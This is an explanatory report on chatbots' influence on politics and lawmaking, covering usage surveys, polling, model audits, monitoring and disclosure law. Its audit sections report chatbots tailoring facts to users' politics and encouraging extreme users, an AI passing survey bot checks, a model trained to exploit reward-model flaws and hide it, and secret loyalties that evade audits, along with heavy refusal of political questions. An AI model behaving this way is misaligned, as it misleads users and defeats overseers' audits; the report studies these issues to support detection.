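### What conversation logs show

Chatbot conversations contain the questions people ask in private. Zu found that politics was much more common in conversations people published through share links (18.7%) than in a large collection released with users' consent from public ChatGPT services (3.3%). People publish what they think others will find interesting, so the higher figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. Even the lower figure may be slightly too high, because in a hand-checked sample, about 23% of the messages the classifier labelled political were not.

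Requests for information or an explanation made up 64.7% of political messages, and opinions or arguments 9.4%. In the collection from ChatGPT services, 4.8% of political conversations were about elections and voting, compared with 18.7% about legislation and policy and a similar share about government services. If chatbots have a slant, it may therefore affect how people understand a new law or a benefit rule more often than it affects whom they vote for. Monitoring that starts a month before an election and stops the day after would miss most of these conversations.

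Logs can show a sudden change. Zu compared conversations just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Trump. The share of US political conversations in which users took a position rose by 8.5 percentage points, with no clear change elsewhere. The comparison measures how users reacted to the news, not to the chatbot. Zu also classified only what users wrote, not the chatbot's replies, so the data can't show whether a reply persuaded anyone.

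An AI company could make the same comparison around a change to its own model. It knows to the minute when a new system prompt takes effect, and it can introduce the change for some users before others. If only the first group began to express different views on a pension reform, the company would have a warning within days. In Zu's ChatGPT collection, 8.2% of political conversations contained a position, or about 2,700 per million conversations of any kind (0.033 × 0.082). A company with hundreds of millions of users would have plenty of these, but few outside researchers have so much data. The check would also require software to classify users' political opinions, which a government or an employer might want to obtain. Keeping only totals and deleting the individual labels would be safer.

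### How many voters ask chatbots

The estimate that 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots to inform their choice comes from *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The study surveyed 2,499 adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had sought political information relevant to their vote, or 13% of the electorate. This is best read as an upper estimate, because when the same survey asked where people had got their political information, only 9% named chatbots, while 54% named television.

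The institute also tested how such use affects people's knowledge. In the first trial, participants researched two of four topics, including immigration and climate change, with either a chatbot or a search engine. They rated true and false statements on a seven-point scale before and after the research. Research made people believe true statements more and false ones less, and the gain was almost identical with both tools. The chatbot users finished 6% to 10% sooner.

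In a second trial, secretly instructing the chatbot to be persuasive made no difference to what people believed. This seems to contradict the experiments in which persuasive chatbots shifted opinions by several points, possibly because the researchers had the chatbot argue for a randomly chosen side. If it pushed some people towards a true statement and others away from it, the average could stay the same even if individuals changed their minds. The trial is therefore good evidence that ordinary chatbots inform people about as well as a search does, but weaker evidence that a slanted one would be harmless. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* adds that results may change with each new model.

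Estimates of how many Americans turn to chatbots for political information in 2026 depend heavily on the question asked. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports a March survey of 1,000 American adults in which about 56% said they never used chatbots to learn about politics, so about 44% did so at least sometimes. The most common purpose, at 24%, was to check something they had seen or heard. CaucusAI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters that asked more narrowly how they would learn about candidates. Only 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot.

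The figure was 21% for voters under 35 and 8% for those over 65. Among people who had not decided which party to support for Congress, it was 9%, compared with 15% of those backing Democrats and 17% of those backing Republicans. The lower figure for undecided voters is mildly reassuring, since they are presumably the easiest to sway. These answers may understate AI use, however, because 62% of all respondents expected to use Google Search, which often places an AI-written summary above its results. People who read these summaries are using AI for political information, but may honestly say they never do. The summaries also make the British trial harder to repeat, because a search engine no longer provides a comparison without AI.

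### Why polls miss an early shift

Polls that measure opinion on a 100-point scale have much the same trouble with small shifts as polls that count each side's supporters. Suppose the 13% who consulted chatbots each moved 3 points in the same direction on a 100-point scale, and nobody else moved. The average would change by 0.13 × 3, or 0.39 points. The number of people needed in each of two separate polls to detect that change is:

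n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and δ is the change in the average. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If σ is 30, each poll needs about 93,000 respondents, or 88,000 if δ is rounded to 0.4.

Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people could reliably detect an average change of about 3.8 points. Every chatbot user would have to move by 29 points to produce that change, which is far more than any experiment has found. A polling company could combine many smaller polls, but a slight change in who agrees to take part could easily shift the average by 0.4 points, and larger samples wouldn't correct for that.

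### When AI answers the poll

Pollsters also assume that their respondents are human. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed that an AI system could complete online surveys while passing the checks meant to catch bots and careless respondents. Older checks, for instance, tested whether respondents had read an instruction properly, which LLMs do very well.

A few fake respondents can noticeably change a poll's result. If 1,000 real people average 50 on a 100-point scale, adding eight AI respondents who all answer 100 raises the average by 0.4 points, as much as the hypothetical shift among all chatbot users. If 1,000 real people are split evenly between two candidates, adding 30 fake supporters of one gives that candidate a lead of about three points.

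People who fake survey responses may have no political purpose. Someone who uses AI to collect survey payments may not tell it which answers to give, and the results would then drift towards the model's own leanings. An official who changed a policy in response would be influenced by AI even though no citizen's opinion had changed. Contaminated polls would also be less useful for checking whether an apparent consensus online is real.

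The most useful safeguard, which predates the problem, is to invite people at randomly chosen home addresses, as some pollsters do. An operator then cannot simply sign up a thousand invented people. Verasight recruits its panel partly in this way, and partly through random text messages and online targeting. The May poll of registered voters used online advertisements and text messages. Advertisements are cheaper than letters, but they let respondents come to the pollster, which makes it easier for fake ones to get in.

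Recruiting people by address does not stop a real panel member from having a chatbot fill in the form. Pollsters can phone a few randomly chosen respondents and repeat some of the questions, or conduct part of the survey in person. This costs more and would still not give an exact count of AI answers. In Verasight's survey, which was itself online, 80% of respondents said they were worried about bots answering surveys that inform government policy and business decisions.

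### Following the same people over time

A panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could detect a shift that separate polls miss. Comparing each person's new answer with their old one largely cancels out the lasting differences between people, which cause much of the variation in a poll. If answers in successive interviews have a correlation of 0.8, interviewing about 18,600 people twice would be enough to detect the 0.39-point change.

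Recording who uses AI helps much more, because the researcher can then look for the 3-point change among users instead of a 0.39-point change spread across everyone. Under the same assumptions, a panel of about 2,800 people, some 360 of them chatbot users, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between users and non-users. If people's answers were less stable, with a correlation of 0.6, the panel would need about 5,600 people.

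Self-reports of AI use would make the result less accurate, particularly if people overlook AI summaries in search results. The study of Russian posts in 2016 used a better method, combining repeated surveys with data on what had appeared in each person's feed. A similar panel today could ask volunteers to share their political conversations with chatbots, including the name and version of the model. Researchers could then check whether people who asked about a bill later moved towards the answer they had received, and whether the views of people using different assistants were diverging.

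Chatbot users differ from other people in age and politics, so a difference in opinion between them and non-users could have a cause other than the chatbots. To address this, the researchers could offer a free subscription to an assistant to a randomly chosen half of the panel and compare the two halves. Many people would ignore the offer, so the panel would have to be larger. A change to one assistant's system prompt allows another comparison. If its users' opinions shift soon afterwards and those of other assistants' users don't, that would suggest the assistant influenced them.

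Even a good panel would miss part of the influence. If users repeat a chatbot's argument to friends who never use one, opinions shift in both groups and the gap between them shrinks. People who agree to share their conversations may also be more careful about what they ask. The panel has to exist before the influence begins, so that there is a record of what people thought beforehand. With monthly interviews, a shift would take at least a month to show up. That is early enough for a bill that spends half a year in committee, but too late for a change in the last week before a referendum.

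## Audits of the models that citizens and officials use

A model audit is a structured test of a model for behaviour its developer has not declared. It can find a slant before the model has changed anyone's mind, whereas a panel can show only what an assistant has already told the people in it. The auditor needs only questions to ask the model and a way to score the answers. But an audit does not show whether people would believe those answers. For example, the 3.5-point shift towards a model's own position described earlier came entirely from models with a hidden instruction to persuade.

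### How auditors measure slant

An unbalanced set of questions can distort an audit's result. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, examined the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that many audits use. Agreeing counts as right-wing on 36 of its 62 statements and as left-wing on only 20, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will look more right-wing than it is.

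The auditor then asks each question many times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently. The auditor also rewords the question to check whether the answer depends on a loaded term. Asking it in other languages, and while posing as different kinds of users, shows whether everyone gets the same answer.

Scoring thousands of answers by hand would take too long, so auditors often use other models as judges. Timoneda used two, from OpenAI and Anthropic, to score answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The judges agreed on 93.9% of their classifications, and when a person checked 700 of them, the person's score was usually within a point of the judges'. Both judges were also among the models being tested, but the main results held when Timoneda used either one alone.

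Auditors need to count refusals separately. If they score a refusal as a neutral 5, a model that refuses everyone gets the same average as one that gives everyone a balanced answer. A model that tells liberals and conservatives what each group wants to hear also gets that average.

Finally, the auditor compares the scores with a reference, such as the views of voters or legislators. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) collected 1,000 two-word phrases typical of Democrats in the US Congress and 1,000 typical of Republicans, then counted how often models used each set. Across a million news articles, the same count correlated strongly (0.80) with independent ratings of the outlets' slant. This method works even when a model never states an opinion. But Rozado points out that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may simply be more common in everyday English,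 so a model that writes plainly could seem to lean left.

### Questionnaires and real votes

Most audits use questionnaires with general policy questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested whether the results carry over to actual decisions. Sixty-six models answered Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, and generally agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. Nine leading models then voted yes or no on 48 federal referendums held between 2021 and 2026, using text from the official booklets sent to voters. Google's Gemini refused 98% of the questions in the main test, so the comparison covers eight models.

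All eight models shifted away from the left. Five agreed most often with the Centre party's voting recommendations, and agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points on average. Part of that fall comes from replacing a four-point scale with a yes-or-no answer, but that change would not explain why the centre overtook the left.

Barmettler also found that a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted (a correlation of −0.25). This is weak evidence because, with only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.55, and the models' questionnaire positions were too close together to predict much.

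The shift is most likely due to caution, because left-wing parties recommend change more often and some models rejected almost any change. xAI's Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A left-right score would not show this bias towards the status quo, which would matter a great deal to a legislator who asked a model whether a bill was a good idea.

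The language of the question also affected some models' answers more than others. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of the votes, but Mistral's model did so on only half. The Mistral model's answers were yes 17% of the time in German and 82% of the time in Romansh, though it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions.

The main test used only the short summary at the start of each booklet. Adding background and arguments changed few answers, though Grok then voted yes somewhat more often. Some of the models' answers may also reflect news reports of the results in their training data. GPT-5.4 matched the real outcome in 47 of the 48 votes, and Barmettler had few votes from after the models' release to test this on.

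A parliament could audit its own assistant by giving it old bills and asking for the summaries, objections and amendments that staff request, since officials do not normally ask a chatbot for a one-word vote.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

An audit can also go wrong because the model adapts its answers to the auditor. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. When the prompt didn't describe the person asking, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. That figure fell to between 14% and 43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican", and rose to between 85% and 93% when it introduced the person as a progressive Democrat.

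Telling the models that the question came from an academic auditor barely changed their answers, perhaps because they already treated the asker as one. When the researchers asked which answer the unnamed person wanted to hear, the models chose the typical Democratic one 75% of the time. A standard audit may therefore partly measure a model's guess at what researchers want to hear. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some of the shift probably occurs because models treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to write like one.

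Auditors can avoid much of this problem by having users reveal their politics gradually in conversation. In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had LLMs play users with various political views, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok without ever stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, recommended different news sources to different users, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. They adapted most to users with extreme views, and sometimes encouraged them to act on those views.

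The most serious finding for lawmaking is that the chatbots' factual answers differed depending on the user. Expressing sympathy with a user's values may only be politeness, but the answer on whether a vaccine is safe should be the same for everyone. Two members of a committee could consult the same assistant about the same bill and come to the debate with different accounts of the facts.

Timoneda used fixed scripts instead of simulated users, which makes the conversations less natural but easier to compare. Across 7,500 conversations with six systems, the user chatted for seven messages, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. One topic was whether pineapple belongs on pizza. All six systems adapted to the user's taste, so any restraint on political topics was not for lack of ability. On abortion, they behaved very differently:

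| System | Share of answers refused | What the other answers were like |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | Averages from 4.8 for strong conservatives to 8.4 for liberals |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | Averages from 0.1 to 8.2, depending on the user |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | Averages from 6.7 to 8.4, depending on the user |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | Averages from 0.1 to 4.1, depending on the user |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate, but strong conservatives got an answer 35% of the time and everyone else 3% |
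| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

The averages for systems that usually refused are based on few answers, so they are much less certain than the refusal rates. On climate change, most systems gave all users the scientific consensus. Grok's answers scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the consensus when it had no information about the user, but 6.8 when the user was a strong sceptic. Roughly a quarter of its answers to sceptics supported the sceptical position outright.

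An audit may also miss adaptation that builds up across conversations. Timoneda tested the commercial models through the developer interface, which may not include every feature of the consumer app. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to store political statements, then asked eight questions on other topics. ChatGPT tailored its answers to the politics it had inferred. An auditor who always starts with a fresh account would not see this, so some test accounts need a history.

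### Comparing how a model treats opposite sides

A model can also treat two sides differently when it knows nothing about the user. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Center for AI Safety, tested this with 50 pairs of topics, such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. The researchers asked models to argue for and against each topic, then had another model compare the paired answers and check for 38 techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side or choosing unrepresentative examples.

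For instance, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity when asked, but declined to attack Islam as a whole and offered instead to criticise particular laws and movements. As with the slanted budget advice, either answer could seem reasonable by itself.

On Phan and colleagues' measure of tone and framing, perfectly matched treatment of both sides would score 100%. The leading commercial models scored from 25% (Grok 4.3) to 47% (Grok 4.1 Fast), so one model's score is a poor guide to another's, even within the same company. A separate score for helpfulness prevents a model from doing well by giving everyone vague answers. Although the researchers call this score "Helpfulness Consistency", it averages the helpfulness of individual answers, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score the same as one that half-helped both.

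Phan and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to reduce the imbalance. For each topic, they generated one answer slanted to the left and one to the right, and rewarded the model for answers that fell between them. They multiplied this reward by a score for helpfulness, so that a balanced but empty answer earned little or nothing. Training on about 1,000 prompts raised the model's score for tone and framing from 21% to 62%, and for helpfulness from 52% to 95%. These scores came from a different judge model than the one used in training, which makes it less likely that Qwen had merely learned to score well with one judge.

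If the slanted examples are lopsided, however, the model learns a skewed idea of balance. The test also used mostly American topics and single questions. CAIS (2026) writes in its summary that models can covertly manipulate users towards political positions, but the study measured how unequal the text was, not whether that text changed anyone's opinion.

### Catching a change that nobody announced

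A developer can change a model the day after an audit, and auditors usually can't test the old version again. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Carnegie Endowment), Metaxa and Engler (2026) therefore argue for asking models a fixed set of questions every day or week and saving the answers.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system Metaxa helped build. It asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and records refusals. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, as Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from 0% to 20%. OpenAI had announced no change in how it handled abortion. Metaxa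 and Engler report that the rate was back to normal a week later, so an audit in August and another in October would have missed the increase.

The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it was. Two newly refused pages accounted for the whole rise to 20%, so there were only about ten pages, and the system asked about each one once per round. Dai and colleagues then repeated some prompts 100 times on GPT-4.1, which had shown a similar rise. The model explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not done so in the regular rounds. Even at that refusal rate, a single probe has a one-in-four chance of missing the problem. The repeated runs make a real change likely, but there was no equally thorough record from before the change.

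The number of probes needed depends on the size of the change. Suppose an assistant declines 10% of questions about a pension bill, and an unannounced update raises this to 20%. By the standard used for the polls earlier (an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm), the number of probes needed both before and after the change is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

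Here p₁ is the old rate and p₂ is the new one. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or 196 probes. An auditor who already had a baseline and sent 28 probes a day would have enough after a week.

| Change | Probes before and after | Time to detect it at 28 probes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals rise from 20% to 60% | 20 | 1 day |
| Refusals rise from 10% to 20% | 196 | 7 days |
| Answers favouring the bill rise from 50% to 55% | 1,561 | 56 days |
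| Refusals rise from 10% to 12% | 3,834 | 137 days |

Auditors can therefore catch large changes within days using few probes, while detecting a slight tilt would take thousands of probes or most of a bill's passage through parliament. The probes should use many questions and wordings, because repeating one question 196 times shows only how the model answers that question.

Watching many topics also produces false alarms. AI Watchman covers 421 topics, and a 5% risk on each would produce about 21 false alarms per round. Reducing the risk of any false alarm across all topics to 5% would raise the number of probes needed from 196 to about 550. An auditor who has saved a good baseline would need fewer probes by testing every topic lightly and retesting only where something looks wrong.

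A model's answers may also change because of the news. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily for four months. It separated questions whose answers should follow events from those whose answers should stay the same, so that a shift in answers to the latter would point to a change in the model. The study found gradual drifts and sudden shifts, some with no known explanation.

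Monitoring also has to include different kinds of users. Timoneda ran the same script about abortion on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July. With refusals counted as 5, the average score barely moved, from 5.1 to 4.7. But when Grok 3 answered strong liberals, its answers averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3's answers to them averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. Both versions gave conservatives conservative answers. Grok 3 is no longer available, so this comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the conversations.

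### When someone hides the slant

All these tests assume that a slant will show up in the model's answers to the auditor's questions, but someone who planted a slant deliberately would try to keep it out of those answers. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed tendency, deliberately trained into a model, to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, mention governments and AI company executives as possible beneficiaries. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies these loyalties by how specific the situations are in which the model acts on them, and by how much the model decides for itself what to do.

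Researchers have trained narrow loyalties into test models, and outside audits failed to detect them. No such loyalty has been confirmed in a model that the public uses. Kwon and colleagues cite a widely used model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. But outsiders were able to notice this behavior, and it would count as a secret loyalty only if someone had intended it.

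Anthropic's 2025 experiment, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, is the best-known test of whether auditors can find a hidden aim. UNU's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives* summarises it. During training, a program called a reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and flaws in the program can lead it to overrate some of them. The researchers trained a chatbot on invented documents describing such flaws, so that it learned to exploit them for higher scores, and also trained it not to admit this. Four teams who didn't know what the researchers had planted then tried to work out what was wrong with the chatbot.

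Three teams succeeded. A tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts helped auditors trace the model's odd behaviour to the invented documents. Searching the training data by meaning sometimes worked too. The team that failed could only send the model questions and read its answers, so it could see the odd behaviour but not the documents that explained it. The model had also learned not to admit to the behaviour.

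One experiment with four teams is thin evidence. If one team had been bound to fail for some unrelated reason, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. The hidden aim also had nothing to do with politics. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it suggests which kinds of access an auditor needs:

| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
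|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Slant on the questions asked, unequal treatment and changes over time | The cause of a slant, and behaviour on questions nobody thought to ask |
| System prompts, filters and a dated log of changes | Whether the operator's instructions explain a slant | Anything the model learned in training |
| Training data and records | Material that taught the model to favour someone | Material missing from the records |
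| The model's internals | Concepts that influence an answer without appearing in it | Concepts that current tools cannot identify |

An auditor can do routine monitoring with only the model's answers, but needs all four kinds of access to support a claim that the model has no secret loyalty, and even then the claim can't be certain. Developers have reason to protect their data and models, so the auditor might work on the developer's computers instead of taking copies. The auditor must also be able to confirm that the version being tested is the one officials use. With an open-weight model, a parliament can inspect the internals itself and keep using the same version, although it may still lack the training data.

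### Measuring slant without a neutral standard

People disagree about what a neutral answer on abortion would be, so it is hard to say how far a model is from neutral. Metaxa and Engler accept that there is no objective way to settle trade-offs such as the one between political neutrality and accuracy. A neutral way of asking is also hard to find. When Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the user as an ordinary American, a student or a retiree, two of the three introductions moved the answers slightly to the right.

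Auditors can avoid part of this problem by measuring whether a model changes over time and whether it treats users unequally. If an assistant explains a pension bill to liberals but refuses to explain it to conservatives, it is treating them unequally, whatever the merits of the bill. If it suddenly becomes more favourable to the bill, someone can ask the developer why.

Both measures still require judgment. A model should change its answer when a law passes or new evidence appears. Comparing opposite topics is harder than comparing users, because someone has to decide which topics are equivalent. Obama and Reagan make a reasonable pair, but a model that gave climate science and its denial equal support would be wrong, even though it treated both sides the same. To address this, Timoneda set different targets in advance, using the middle of the scale for abortion and the scientific consensus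 for climate change.

Comparing a model's answers over time or between users would not reveal a slant that the model has had since its release and shows to every user. Auditors need an outside reference to find that slant, and the choice of reference is political. An auditor can publish comparisons with several references, such as each party's legislators, a representative sample of voters and the results of past referendums. If a model is close to the same party in all of these comparisons, few people would call it neutral. If the comparisons give different results, as they did in Switzerland, averaging them into one score would hide the differences.

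## Disclosure rules and what they have achieved

An audit can show that a model has a slant, but not which bills or letters it helped to write. The people who used the model usually know, and disclosure rules require them to say so. A labelling duty requires AI-produced text to be labelled as such for readers. A record-keeping duty preserves the prompts, drafts and edits so that an auditor or a court can inspect them later. A sponsorship duty requires a campaign to disclose who paid for it, whether or not it used AI.

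If the letters written with Philip Morris's writing tool had carried AI labels, the European Commission would have learned only that AI had written them. With a notice naming the sponsor, it would have known that a tobacco company had supplied the arguments. A record of each user's answers and the resulting text would have shown which arguments the senders had chosen themselves.

### What parliaments ask of their members

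The main international standard for parliaments is a set of voluntary guidelines that the Inter-Parliamentary Union released in December 2024 (IPU, 2024). The guidelines recommend small pilot projects, human oversight and transparency. The part on transparency, *Ethical principles*, advises parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version used, and to document their AI processes from design to deployment.

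Italy's Chamber of Deputies has since adopted its own guidelines. Transparency is one of their five basic rules, according to Adnkronos' *IA, arriva il vademecum per i deputati*. But Open's *Il vademecum per i deputati su come usare l'Ai* (2026) reports that they add no obligations to existing law. They suggest that deputies disclose AI use when AI has contributed significantly to material meant for circulation. They also warn that an AI summary can leave out important positions even when every fact in it is correct. A deputy who voted against a bill because of such a summary would have nothing to disclose, having circulated nothing.

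Rafael Silveira e Silva, a consultant to Brazil's Senate, looked for stricter rules and found few. According to his *Fluência sem compreensão* (2026), no Brazilian legislature, national or local, requires members to declare that AI helped write a bill. The European Parliament doesn't either, although about 2,100 of its staff, roughly a fifth, reportedly use general-purpose chatbots to draft amendments, speeches and questions. The Parliament is building an internal platform for controlled access to commercial models, which should keep confidential drafts off outside servers but will not show which amendments AI wrote. Binding guidelines would apparently require changing the Parliament's rules of procedure.

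Binding duties on members therefore seem to be rare, if any exist, so we can only judge voluntary advice, which has a poor record. Suvanto and colleagues note that British government guidance recommends that officials "clearly signpost" AI-generated content, but they report that disclosure is largely missing from published parliamentary texts and that politicians rarely say they have used AI. Politicians have a reason to keep quiet, since nearly half of British respondents in a survey the paper cites did not support members of parliament using AI assistants.

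Institutions are more willing to describe their own use of AI. In the Parliament of Australia's *AI transparency statement*, the department that runs parliament's services names Microsoft's Copilot Chat as its recommended tool and says it uses AI only for internal administration. But people on the parliamentary network can open other chatbots after clicking past a warning, and because the statement is about the department's own work, it does not show how members' offices use those chatbots.

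### Two Brazilian bills

A case from 2023 suggests what declaring AI use could change. In June, Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, submitted a bill to stop residents being charged for replacing stolen water meters. ChatGPT had written it from a one-sentence request, adding a 30-day deadline for replacing a meter and a consequence for missing it, neither of which Rosário had thought of. Every committee and the full council approved the bill unanimously, and the mayor signed it on 23 November. About a week later, Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written it, according to Unbias the News' *Is AI becoming democracy's little helper?*, and said he did not know where the 30 days had come from.

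This is one of the clearest known cases of AI influence on a law, because no person came up with the deadline. If Rosário had declared the bill's origin when he submitted it, the committees would have had about five months to ask about the deadline. Instead, they learned of the origin only after the bill had passed.

In February of the same year, a member of the Santa Catarina state assembly introduced a bill that would make the state publish its medicine stocks every month. When introducing it, he announced from the podium that it had first been drafted with the same kind of tool. His legal staff had already revised the text. Silveira e Silva concludes that the arrangements around a tool matter more than the tool itself, but accepts that two cases, partly reconstructed from press reports, can only illustrate the point. The cases also can't separate the effect of disclosure from that of review.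 The Santa Catarina staff corrected the draft before the assembly knew about it, so the review may have mattered more than the disclosure.

Silveira e Silva also infers from Rosário's pride in the experiment that legislators use AI openly, which would make detection unnecessary. The case only partly supports this, because Rosário kept quiet about using AI until the bill had become law, and politicians who want credit for being modern are the most likely to disclose it. The rarity of disclosure in Britain and Sweden is better evidence of what most users do.

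### What the EU's AI Act covers

Il Sole 24 Ore's *Human oversight and content creators always remaining responsible for content* summarises Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated. The duty, which took effect on 2 August 2026, is narrower than it sounds because it exempts text that has gone through human review or editorial control.

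That exemption probably covers most political text. A press officer who reads an AI-written statement and takes responsibility for it does not have to label it. The exemption makes sense for typing errors and invented facts, which a reviewer can catch, but less sense for slant, since a reviewer may approve a one-sided summary without noticing what is missing. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a citizen can send an AI-written letter to a ministry without labelling it.

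Article 50 also requires developers to mark generated content in a way that software can read. For text, a developer can make the model slightly favour certain words, which leaves a pattern known as a watermark. Suvanto and colleagues point out that this relies on the cooperation of whoever deploys the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer can leave the watermark out, and heavy rewriting can weaken it.

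The Act sets stricter duties, including documentation, logging and human oversight, for systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems include AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect that July, postponed them for this category to 2 December 2027. They will therefore not be in force for the French presidential election in April 2027.

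The word "intended" narrows the category further. The category clearly covers a campaign's persuasion bot, but probably not a general assistant with a slant, because its developer did not build it to sway voters. Lawmaking is not on the list. Unbias the News objects that a system built to help judges interpret the law counts as high-risk, while one that helps legislators write it does not. According to legal scholars cited by Silveira e Silva, the Commission could in theory extend the list, but the procedure is slow and people would dispute whether drafting a law is a "democratic process" in the Act's sense. Even if the list were extended, another clause exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already completed. A supplier could claim this exemption for a tool that summarises amendments, although its summaries may affect how members vote.

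### Naming the sponsor of an advertisement

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It requires political advertisements to carry a label that names the sponsor and directs readers to details such as how much the sponsor paid. The definition of political advertising includes messages designed to influence legislation as well as votes. The regulation requires disclosure of AI use only when AI helps choose who sees an advertisement, not when it writes the text. For most purposes that is the right priority, because readers learn more from knowing who sponsored an advertisement, such as a gas company, than from knowing which chatbot wrote it.

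Google responded in November 2024 by announcing that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU, and Meta followed in July 2025. Both complained of legal uncertainty. As a result, voters there see fewer labelled advertisements on the largest platforms, while a campaign can still spread its message through accounts that pose as private citizens and name no sponsor. Fewer new advertisements also enter the platforms' archives, which journalists use to trace spending. A disclosure rule that is expensive to follow can therefore reduce the information available.

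### American states and the courts

The first disclosure rules in American states covered bots. Since July 2019, California has banned people from passing a bot off as a human to influence a vote in an election, but they may use one if they disclose that it is a bot. The law applies only to websites and apps with at least 10 million American visitors a month. It would not have covered the comments on the Los Angeles clean-air rules, because they went to a regulator and did not concern an election.

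More than 20 states have also passed laws on synthetic images, audio or video in election campaigns, and many allow such material if it carries a label. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement with a synthetic version of her voice, sued California over its laws in 2024. The federal judge, John Mendez, noted that the label one law required would have filled Kohls's whole screen, and in August 2025 he struck down that law because it violated free speech. He also struck down a law that required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election material, because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

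Rules that require sponsors to identify themselves have fared better in American courts. In 1954 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring paid lobbyists to register, and in 2010 it upheld rules requiring political advertisements to name their sponsor. Neither decision concerned AI, but they suggest that a state law requiring a company to put its name on a letter-writing tool would be more likely to survive a court challenge than one requiring a label on every letter.

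### Lobbying registers

No lobbying register appears to require an organisation to declare that AI wrote its campaign messages. The British register would miss most such campaigns anyway, because it covers only consultants who communicate personally with ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of clients. WFD and POPVOX Foundation's *How artificial intelligence and large language models may impact transparency* argues that an AI-written message from a consultant to a minister should already count, but that indirect lobbying could escape the register. A company that got thousands of citizens to send letters through its own tool would not have to register, because it would be neither a consultant nor the sender.

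WFD, a British public body that supports democracy abroad, and POPVOX Foundation, an American non-profit, want the law to mention AI-assisted lobbying explicitly and to make lobbyists report their spending, including on AI. Canada's register is closer to this proposal because its lobbyists must already declare appeals that urge the public to press officials on an issue. Adding a question about AI tools to that form would be easy, and the duty to answer would fall on the organiser rather than on citizens who accept help with a letter.

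### The Dutch ruling on Philip Morris

Without such a rule, opponents of Philip Morris's tool had to use tobacco law. Doctors and health organisations complained to the Dutch Advertising Code Committee on 5 June 2026. Six days later, Dutch members of parliament tabled a motion calling the campaign a "very undesirable and improper" way for the industry to influence policy (Krul, 2026, *Motie van het lid Krul c.s*). On 7 August the committee ruled that the campaign broke the ban on tobacco advertising.

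Philip Morris argued that the campaign was neutral communication. The committee rejected this because the company owned and paid for the text generator and its materials consistently praised alternatives to cigarettes. Presenting the campaign as an invitation to a consultation did not make it less commercial, DutchNews.nl reports.

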